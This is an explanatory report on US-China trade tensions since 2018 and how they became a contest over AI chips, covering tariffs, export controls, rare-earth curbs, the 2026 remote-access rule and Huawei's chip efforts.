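# US-China Trade Tensions, the AI Race and the Contest over World Order

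## What the United States and China are competing over

The United States and China are the world's two largest economies and its two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). They have been in a trade dispute since 2018, and since 2022 it has increasingly concerned the computer chips on which AI depends. Both governments regard progress in AI as vital to their economies and armed forces, according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Despite the dispute, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists a longer trade truce and better communication on AI risks among the results. Some officials and analysts still fear that the rivalry is pushing both countries to develop AI faster than they otherwise would, and that whichever country leads may gain decisive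 influence over the world order.

### Who sets the rules

World order means the rules, institutions, alliances and technical standards by which states deal with one another, and the power to set them. The term is vague unless one specifies who set them and how. Most writers on the subject mean one particular order. Patrick's *World Order* traces it to the United States, which built it after 1945 by persuading, rewarding and sometimes coercing other states. RAND's *Building a Sustainable International Order*, a research project for the US Defense Department, counts economic institutions, security organisations and liberal political norms among its parts.

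In July 1944, delegates from forty-four countries settled the rules for international money at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. The economist John Maynard Keynes, representing Britain, wanted a global central bank above national governments. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury wanted a more limited fund of dollars and gold, paid in by members, that a country could draw on when it could not pay for its imports. White largely got his way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the Bretton Woods System* attributes this more to American wealth than to the merits of his plan. The United States held more than 60 percent of the world's gold reserves, so any agreement had to suit Washington. The conference created the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, and a system of fixed exchange rates that rested on a US promise to redeem foreign currencies for gold. President Nixon ended that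 promise in 1971, but the dollar kept its central place.

Bretton Woods is a useful precedent for judging the claim that a lead in AI would let a country write international rules. The United States turned its material lead into institutions that outlasted the dollar's link to gold. But this took weeks of bargaining and an offer that other countries had reason to accept, and the Soviet Union never joined.

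Trade rules took longer. Governments completed the charter of a planned third institution, for trade, in March 1948, but the US Senate never ratified it (United Nations, 2021). Instead, a provisional treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, supplied the rules for much of world trade from 1948 to 1994, according to *The GATT years* by the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO then replaced the agreement.

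A security guarantee is a promise to fight for another country. The Stimson Center's *Assessing American Alliances Interactive Map Guide & FAQ* (2026) counts an agreement as a guarantee only if it is written and clearly obliges the United States to defend, or attack, territory it does not control. Rights to use a base or buy weapons do not qualify. Defense One's *Mapped* (2017) counted more than 50 countries with US defence commitments. The United States supports these commitments with at least 128 overseas bases in at least 51 countries, according to *U.S. Overseas Basing* (Nicastro and Tilghman, 2024).

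The United States and China also compete over technical standards, though this attracts less attention. These shared specifications let a phone from one country work on a network in another. Companies and governments negotiate them in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. A company whose patented method becomes part of a standard can collect fees from everyone who follows it, and its competitors have to redesign their products.

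America's position in the contest over world order depends partly on its own choices. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). American influence over international rules could therefore shrink for reasons unrelated to which country builds better AI models, which complicates any claim about AI and world order.

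### What a frontier model is made from

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Some developers keep their models on their own machines and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used the term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The term does not refer to a particular level of ability.

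To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions slightly better. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but a large model needs so much of it that thousands of specialised chips have to work in parallel for weeks. Developers call this computing power compute, and they need it again to run the finished model for users. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which figures exist, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI.

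American companies dominate chip design. Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD also design their own chips. China's Huawei had roughly 6% of chips in 2025. Most designers have no factories for these chips and send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company with about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC combines each processor with high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, which comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. To etch its finest circuits, which have features smaller than a virus, TSMC also needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

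A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain so concentrated that the state controlling it can cut others off. The chip supply chain has several, but few are in the United States. Washington can order Nvidia not to sell to China, but it needs Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's machines out, and most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. US leverage over chips therefore depends partly on leverage over allies, several of which, Epoch AI notes, also control exports of chipmaking equipment. US security guarantees may help win allies' cooperation, but they are not the only reason for it.

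Finished chips go into data centres. The United States hosts 5,427 of these, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. However, a Chinese developer can use chips without owning or importing them, by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. Controls on chip shipments alone do not stop this practice, known as remote access.

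China is better placed in electricity. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, and the world's AI data centres together had a capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* treats power as the deciding factor in where companies build them. A load of 30 gigawatts equals about 5% of the average load on the US grid but only 2.5% of that on China's (Epoch AI, 2025), so China's grid carries about twice as much. These figures don't show how much spare power either country has or how quickly a new data centre can get a connection.

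China's other strength is in minerals. Rare earths are a group of metals whose main strategic use is in permanent magnets. Mining them is easier than processing them for magnets, which requires concentrating the ore, separating the mixed metals into individual oxides, and turning those into metal and then alloy powder. China had 85% of rare-earth refining in 2025, down from over 90% in 2023, according to *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its share of mining is lower, at 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, by the IEA's count. China is also the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA examined, with an average share of 70%.

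These minerals are less directly linked to AI than chips are. But gallium and germanium go into semiconductors, and Electric Energy Online (2026) lists AI and chipmaking among the industries that China's October 2025 rare-earth controls put at risk. After China introduced an earlier set of controls in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut production or stop it temporarily, the IEA reports.

Neither government has a comparable hold over data or people. Much of the training material comes from the public internet, and careful selection can partly substitute for scale. According to Stanford HAI, the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results similar to those of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It does so through pruning, deduplication and curation of its training data. Developers can also use distillation, training a model on the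 outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities at low cost. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on figures from The Economist, ranks China and the United States ahead of all other countries in top AI talent. The evidence is thin, since such rankings rest on published papers and leading companies do not publish all their work.

### Tariffs, export controls and the record since 2018

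A tariff is a tax on imports. It makes foreign goods more expensive, and governments use it to protect home producers, raise money or put pressure on a trading partner. The goods can still cross the border, although few do at triple-digit rates like those of the 2025 tariff war, described in ChinaTechNews.com's *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026). An export control forbids or requires a license for the sale of a product or technology to particular countries or firms, or for particular uses. A government uses one to deny a rival the product or technology, and gives up some of its own companies' sales to do so. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep an edge in AI, as Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Tariffs suit bargaining because each side can cut them by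 as much as the other does. Export controls are harder to give up in negotiations if a government believes they protect its security, though both governments have at times relaxed or paused theirs.

The main events, in order:

- 2018: The United States puts tariffs on Chinese goods, and China responds with its own.
- May 2019: Washington requires US firms to obtain a licence before selling to Huawei.
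- October 2022: Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- April 2025: A tariff war escalates, and China introduces export controls on rare earths.
- Autumn 2025: The two governments agree on a truce, and China delays a wider set of rare-earth controls by a year.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and a joint Board of Trade follows.
- September 2026: They meet in Washington and agree on tariff cuts and an AI dialogue, the subject of Reuters' *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026); the truce now runs to 10 January 2027.
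- November 2026: Washington restricts remote access to its chips, the presidents meet in Shenzhen, and China extends a pause on curbs on three minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

Ng expected a fourth meeting at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

### From trade dispute to world order: the chain of claims

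The argument that connects tariffs to world order has six steps. Trade disputes lead each government to withhold goods the other needs. These restrictions push the other to build its own supply and to hurry, and fear adds to the pressure through a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. Negotiation could slow both sides down, but the two governments have not agreed on any limit to the pace of AI development. One country then gets ahead, and its lead may last because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build better AI, which may then improve its successor even faster. The lead brings military superiority and, in the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Finally, the leader uses its position to reshape rules, alliances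 and markets.

| Link | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions speed up AI development | Chinese firms and agencies invest more in chips and models after a restriction than they had planned | Chip shortages delay Chinese models, or the investment follows plans older than the restrictions |
| Mutual fear produces a race | Officials fund AI or relax safety rules in response to specific moves by the rival | Commercial demand explains the spending, and officials invoke the rival mainly to win arguments at home |
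| Failed talks remove the brakes | One side offers a limit that it would keep if the other did, and the talks collapse | Neither side wants a limit on any terms, or domestic rules slow developers without a treaty |
| A lead in AI lasts | The gap widens as AI does more of the research | Followers keep catching up within months, for instance through distillation |
| A lead brings military dominance | AI gives one side an advantage that the other cannot offset, even with nuclear weapons | Nuclear deterrence holds, or armed forces take years to put new models to use |
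| A lead reshapes world order | Other states accept the leader's standards and terms because they depend on its AI | States buy from both countries, or the order changes for reasons unrelated to AI |

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If, for illustration, each link had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have a chance of about 12%. A low probability for the chain would not make the outcome unlikely, because it could come about in other ways. A country could gain a lasting lead through ordinary commercial competition, without any trade dispute, and the consequences for world order might be much the same.

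The claims about trade and fear are also hard to test because nobody can observe a China that faced no chip controls, or an American AI industry without a Chinese rival. The available evidence is timing, stated motives and comparisons with what companies had already planned, and each of these can mislead. For example, a minister who announces new funding for chips the week after a US restriction may have had the budget ready for a year.

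## How the trade dispute became a dispute over AI chips

### Tariffs, ZTE and Huawei

The legal case for Trump's first tariffs on China was about technology, although he had campaigned on closing the US trade deficit with China, which was about $375 billion in goods in 2017. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of making foreign companies hand over technology in return for access to its market, and of stealing trade secrets by hacking. The US imposed the tariffs in stages from July 2018, and China responded with its own. By the end of 2019 the US tariffs covered roughly two-thirds of imports from China.

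Tariffs are poorly suited to that complaint because they don't keep American designs out of China. The main promise in the two governments' January 2020 settlement concerned the trade balance. China agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics later calculated that it had bought none of the extra. President Biden still kept most of the tariffs.

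Congress had meanwhile passed a law better suited to technology than tariffs were. Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, about five weeks after the first tariffs, as part of the annual defence bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, still issues its chip rules under that law, including *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

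The first big cases against Chinese technology companies mixed security with trade. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and had to halt its main operations within weeks. Trump then reversed the ban as a favour to Xi, and ZTE paid a $1 billion fine in exchange. In May 2019, days after trade talks broke down, the department restricted American sales to Huawei, which US prosecutors had charged with evading sanctions on Iran. A month later, after meeting Xi in Osaka, Trump said that American firms could go on selling to Huawei.

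The tariff war does not fully explain these bans. The House Intelligence Committee had called both companies a security threat in 2012, when hardly anyone expected one. The president's willingness to settle security cases in trade talks was new to the trade dispute.

Under Biden, technology controls became separate from trade negotiations again. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. The administration imposed the chip controls three weeks later. It gave military reasons for them and did not offer to lift them in exchange for anything.

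### How a chip control works

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips as a class to all buyers in China, along with equipment for making advanced chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened these rules a year later. Officials needed a definition that a customs lawyer could apply, so they defined the class by a numerical threshold.

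Total processing performance, or TPP, is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Its TPP is about the same with 16-bit numbers, because the chip performs half as many operations per second on them.

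Chip designers can respond to any such threshold by making chips that fall just below it. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon began selling the A800 and H800 in China, which kept most of the computing power of the restricted chips but had slower links. The 2023 revision removed the link speed test and set the main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. The H20 was weak for training, but it had fast memory, which is very important for running finished models for users.

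A chip above the threshold can still go to China if the exporter gets a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they consider each application without a presumption either way. The government can therefore loosen or tighten a control considerably by changing the review policy, without moving the threshold.

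Most of these chips come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, where American law would not normally apply. The bureau controls them through the foreign direct product rule, under which certain products made abroad with American software, technology or equipment need a US licence as if they had come from the United States. In 2020 the bureau applied a version of this rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. The rule now covers advanced computing chips sent to destinations worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foreign company that ignores the rule risks losing access to American technology, which almost every advanced chipmaker needs.

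A separate test covers foreign products that contain American parts. It usually applies only when those parts make up more than a set share of the product's value, which is 25% for most goods going to China.

The controls described so far apply to particular products, while the Entity List applies to particular buyers. Once a company is on the list, a supplier needs a licence to sell it goods covered by US export rules, sometimes including ordinary ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security can add a company without proving a violation in court. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

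The bureau has also tried to control sales to Chinese companies operating abroad. Since November 2023 an exporter of advanced chips has needed a licence for any customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. The bureau restated this rule in May 2026, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The same guidance let legitimate data centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Chinese companies therefore faced a barrier to buying chips abroad, but they could still rent time on chips that others owned.

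The Biden administration's broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set up tiered licensing worldwide and controlled the trained parameters of some models. It was meant to keep advanced AI from hostile users while giving trusted countries access to large clusters of chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. Allies and chip companies objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it had no full replacement for the next eighteen months.

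### Why each side could hurt the other

In "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article in *International Security*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks are lopsided. Money, data and components tend to flow through a few hubs, since a hub with many users attracts more. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their argument disputed an older view in political science that trade ties make states careful because both sides lose if the ties break.

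One of their main cases was SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. American officials gained access to its records after the attacks of September 2001. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Their theory fits chips and minerals well, but a government can use a hub on its territory only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. China had dominated rare-earth refining for years before it had much of a system for licensing exports by user and purpose. It passed a general export control law in 2020 and by 2025 had lists of restricted foreign firms similar to the American lists. The United States had strong laws but few of the factories, which is why the foreign direct product rule is so important to it.

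The chip dispute also involves the panopticon effect, though this gets less attention than the chokepoints. Applicants under the 2026 policy to export H200s to China must list remote users who have a location or parent company in China or seven other places. Washington therefore learns something about who uses American chips even when it approves the sale.

China's restrictions on magnets do damage sooner than American restrictions on chips. A car plant that runs out of magnets stops within weeks, as some did in 2025. An AI laboratory that cannot buy new chips still has its old ones, and the shortage starts to limit what it can train a year or two later. If that is right, China's restrictions are better for forcing a quick concession, and the American ones are better for holding a competitor back. That would help explain why Washington has so often been the side seeking a truce.

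### One cycle of retaliation, autumn 2025

In April 2025 tariffs reached 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones. China also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and banned sales of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to 16 American firms, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Talks in Geneva in May cut tariffs by 115 percentage points on each side, a deal the White House described in *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025). But China was slow to grant rare-earth licences and Washington withheld chip-design software, so the two sides met again in London in June to repair the agreement. By then, trade negotiators were spending much of their time on export controls.

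The dispute escalated again on 29 September with the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a subsidiary of a listed Chinese firm could usually buy American technology if it was not itself on the Entity List. Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains that the new rule automatically extended the licence requirements to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The bureau saw the rule as closing an obvious loophole, but Chinese officials, who had held trade talks with the Americans in Madrid two weeks earlier, saw it as a large new restriction in the middle of a truce.

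China replied on 9 October. It added five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) to its export controls, along with processing equipment and some battery materials. For the first time it claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. This copied the foreign reach of American export law, which Beijing had long denounced. The threshold was 0.1% of a product's value, far below the American 25%. China also announced case-by-case review of rare-earth exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses.

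The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on critical software.

China's control came ten days after the Affiliates Rule, but one so elaborate takes longer than that to draft. Chinese officials had probably prepared it earlier and used the rule as the occasion to issue it. The order of events therefore makes each measure look more like a response to the previous one than it probably was.

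Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China paused its October controls and agreed to let shipments resume from Nexperia, a chipmaker whose products carmakers needed, and Washington dropped the 100% tariff, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). In the same trade deal, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, an export control written for security reasons, for a year and halved a 20% tariff it had linked to the fentanyl trade, while China promised to buy soybeans.

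The two sides described the result slightly differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that China agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. China dropped the newer controls it had threatened but kept the April licensing system. A year later, Global Rift found, exporters still needed case-by-case licences for seven elements, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets for cars and missiles.

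| Measure | At Busan | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | One-year suspension | Suspension runs to 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls (October 2025) | One-year suspension | Suspension runs to 10 January 2027 |
| Additional 100% US tariff (threat of October 2025) | Withdrawn | Never took effect |
| China's ban on dual-use sales to 16 US firms (April 2025) | One-year suspension | Extended by two months from 10 November |
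| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US (December 2024) | One-year suspension | Suspension runs to 27 January 2027 |
| China's licensing of seven rare earths (April 2025) | General licences promised | Still in force |
| US controls on advanced AI chips (October 2022) | No change | Still in force, with H200 sales possible under licence |

In the last renewals, Washington extended the suspension of its expanded end-user controls by only two months (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). China did the same for its tariffs, port fees and restrictions on American firms (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). Neither government had much reason to repeal its rules, because a suspended rule is easy to keep and can return on a fixed date without a new decision. China also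 suspended its general export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony but kept a separate ban on sales of dual-use goods to the American military (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

### H200 licences and the tariff ruling

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The bureau put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

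Some of the conditions concern what China might do with the chips, and the rest protect American buyers from shortages. A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export, and the Chinese customer has to screen its own users. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders.

Under the January rule, a company in Shanghai could get case-by-case review for H200s it wanted to install in China, but still faced a presumption of denial if it wanted them for a data centre in Malaysia. It seems odd that the rule favoured the location where American officials would find it hardest to check on the chips. Money may be part of the explanation, because chips for China had to pass through the United States, where Trump had just put a 25% import tariff on them.

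In February the Supreme Court took away much of the president's freedom to set tariffs. It ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most of Trump's 2025 tariffs, does not authorize tariffs. The 2018 tariffs survived because they rest on a different statute. Trump quickly introduced a global tariff under a 1974 trade law, but that law caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days unless Congress agrees to more. He would now find it much harder to impose a sudden 100% tariff like the one he threatened in October 2025.

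The ruling did not affect export controls, which the bureau can issue without prior notice or public comment under authority that Congress explicitly granted. The ruling therefore made them relatively more convenient, though there is no direct evidence that this is why the administration used them in November.

Tensions over ordinary trade had eased by then, helped by the September tariff cuts and the Board of Trade, which gave officials a standing forum for commercial matters. But Ng reported that chips and export controls were still in dispute when the presidents met in Shenzhen.

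### The remote-access rule and the Megaspeed case

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computers through the cloud was not an export under American rules, and it repeated that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It mattered little in 2009 who rented time on a server, but by 2026 the opinion left remote access open to Chinese AI developers.

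The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, pushed the US government to act. *Recursive Self-Denial* (Rhodium Group, 2026) summarises reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted its Bureau of Industry and Security. The department then reportedly delayed an Entity List decision for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for one. The reports became public in November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the remote-access rule as the first policy response.

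The Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is unusual for an agency to disclose this in its own press release, and it suggests that the White House no longer trusted the normal channel.

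The rule still does not legally treat renting as an export, so it restricts the supply of chips to data centres instead. A supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. That is about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each. Small Chinese customers can still rent what they need under this limit, but it is too low for frontier laboratories, which train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

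Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against obvious workarounds. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before reallocating them to Chinese customers above the limit. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply. Operators that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind are open to challenge. The rule's effect will depend heavily on how "knows" is interpreted, since a customer can hide who owns it.

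The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone could pass them on to China. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. The administration thus brought back something like the AI Diffusion Rule's licensing for these five countries in the same document that formally repealed that rule.

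A week later the bureau put Megaspeed on the Entity List with six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American companies now need a licence to sell them technology, and officials will presume that applications should be denied (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 2026). The bureau cited a significant risk of diversion but did not find that any had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Several of the seven have Megaspeed in their names. Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended under the Busan truce, listing the parent company would not automatically have covered its subsidiaries, so officials had to name each one. The owners of such a business can still register another company that the listing does not cover.

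Beijing protested on 17 November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and said it went against what the two sides had agreed. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule still took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Five days later, the Commerce Ministry renewed its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, choosing not to use a strong source of leverage, at least for now.

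### Security policy or bargaining item

The administration's handling of Nvidia's H20 is hard to reconcile with the idea that chip controls are purely a matter of security, since such controls would change with the danger or the technology and not in response to Chinese concessions. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, because of the risk that it would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it said it would grant licences, although the chip was no less powerful. Bessent said the H20 had been leverage in the Geneva and London talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of sales to China's supply of magnets. In the autumn the administration also suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of its trade bargaining with China.

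The most advanced chips, however, have stayed off limits through Geneva, London, Busan and all three summits of 2026. If Washington regarded every control as negotiable, it would also have had good reason to delay the remote-access rule until after Shenzhen, or to offer to drop it there.

Commercial motives explain the approval of H200 sales better than either account does, since China made no public concession in return and its officials were discouraging Chinese companies from relying on American chips. Nvidia wanted the sales, the Treasury got a share, and some in the administration believed that Chinese developers who use American chips will stay dependent on them. Rhodium Group associates this last argument with Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other technology figures close to the White House.

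The United States has treated the most advanced chips as a security matter and the tier below them as something to sell or trade, and the boundary between the two has moved quickly. In July 2025 the best chip Washington would license for China was the H20. By December it was the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP). Newer American chips came out in between, so the gap between the best licensed chip and the best American chip shrank by less than that figure suggests. Still, no published security assessment explains why the boundary moved so far in five months.

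One problem with mixing the two purposes is that it rewards both governments for inventing new restrictions. China suspended its October 2025 controls within weeks and got the Affiliates Rule suspended in return, which was a good deal for China because its controls had barely begun to operate. Chinese experts quoted by Ma urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage, advice that also applies to Beijing.

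It also weakens the signal Washington means to send with each control. Chinese officials who remember the H20 can wonder what Washington would accept in exchange for lifting a rule that it says exists only to protect its security. If Washington does relax a rule, they can recall the restrictions of April 2025 and doubt that the chips will keep coming. Both doubts make building a domestic supply look safer. American allies have a similar problem, since Washington asks them to give up sales to support controls that it may later trade away.

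There is also a case for keeping controls negotiable. A government has no reason to offer anything in return for lifting a control that the other side will never lift, and the truce did keep minerals moving. If both sides had treated every measure as a matter of national survival, the exchange of October 2025 would probably not have ended in three weeks.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, with an end to H200 licences, would double the American advantage in computing power over China in 2027, from six times to twelve. Under a more transactional policy, in which Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the advantage would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to between three and five times by 2030. Both scenarios depend heavily on how many chips China can make for itself. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled middle course is more likely than either, partly because it expects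 fear of Chinese retaliation to keep Washington from committing to strict controls.

Decisions about trade and chips are likely to get mixed up because their deadlines are close together. The main suspensions on both sides expire in January 2027, and existing data centres need their licences by mid-February. American officials will be deciding who may rent chips to Chinese companies in the same weeks that they are asking Beijing to keep exporting minerals.

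## Whether trade restrictions slow Chinese AI or speed it up

Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls deprive Chinese developers of compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats AI as the real target of the controls and semiconductors only as the means, because the most capable systems need exponentially growing amounts of computing power. By CSIS's figures, OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and a frontier model in 2030 may need millions. A developer that cannot get enough chips has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

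Critics of the controls expect them to backfire. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy a Huawei chip when Nvidia sold a faster one with better software, so Huawei lacked customers to fund its next chip and find the faults in its current one. The controls took away the better chips and gave Huawei those customers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from August 2026, counts a protected home market among China's structural advantages, because steady demand lets companies cut costs, pay for research and justify bigger factories.

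A shortage of compute affects models within a year or two, while a protected market may take a decade to produce competitive chips. The controls may therefore be working despite Huawei's rapid growth, and they may still backfire later even if a Chinese model is delayed now.

### Huawei's chips and SMIC's factories

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) reported in June that Huawei and a smaller rival, Cambricon, were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. Huawei executive Eric Xu has since said that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Higher sales there are weak evidence of quality, because Chinese customers could not legally import Nvidia's best chips.

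In September Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters. It also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that the new chips will go on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best. Huawei tries to make up the difference by linking large numbers of chips into clusters.

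Manufacturing is the harder problem for China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres, which TSMC began mass-producing in 2018. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to etch its finest circuits in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and spoils more chips.

The same analysis tests whether Huawei could compensate with quantity. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's total computing power would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls despite the fivefold growth in Huawei's output because Nvidia sells more chips each year and each one is more powerful.

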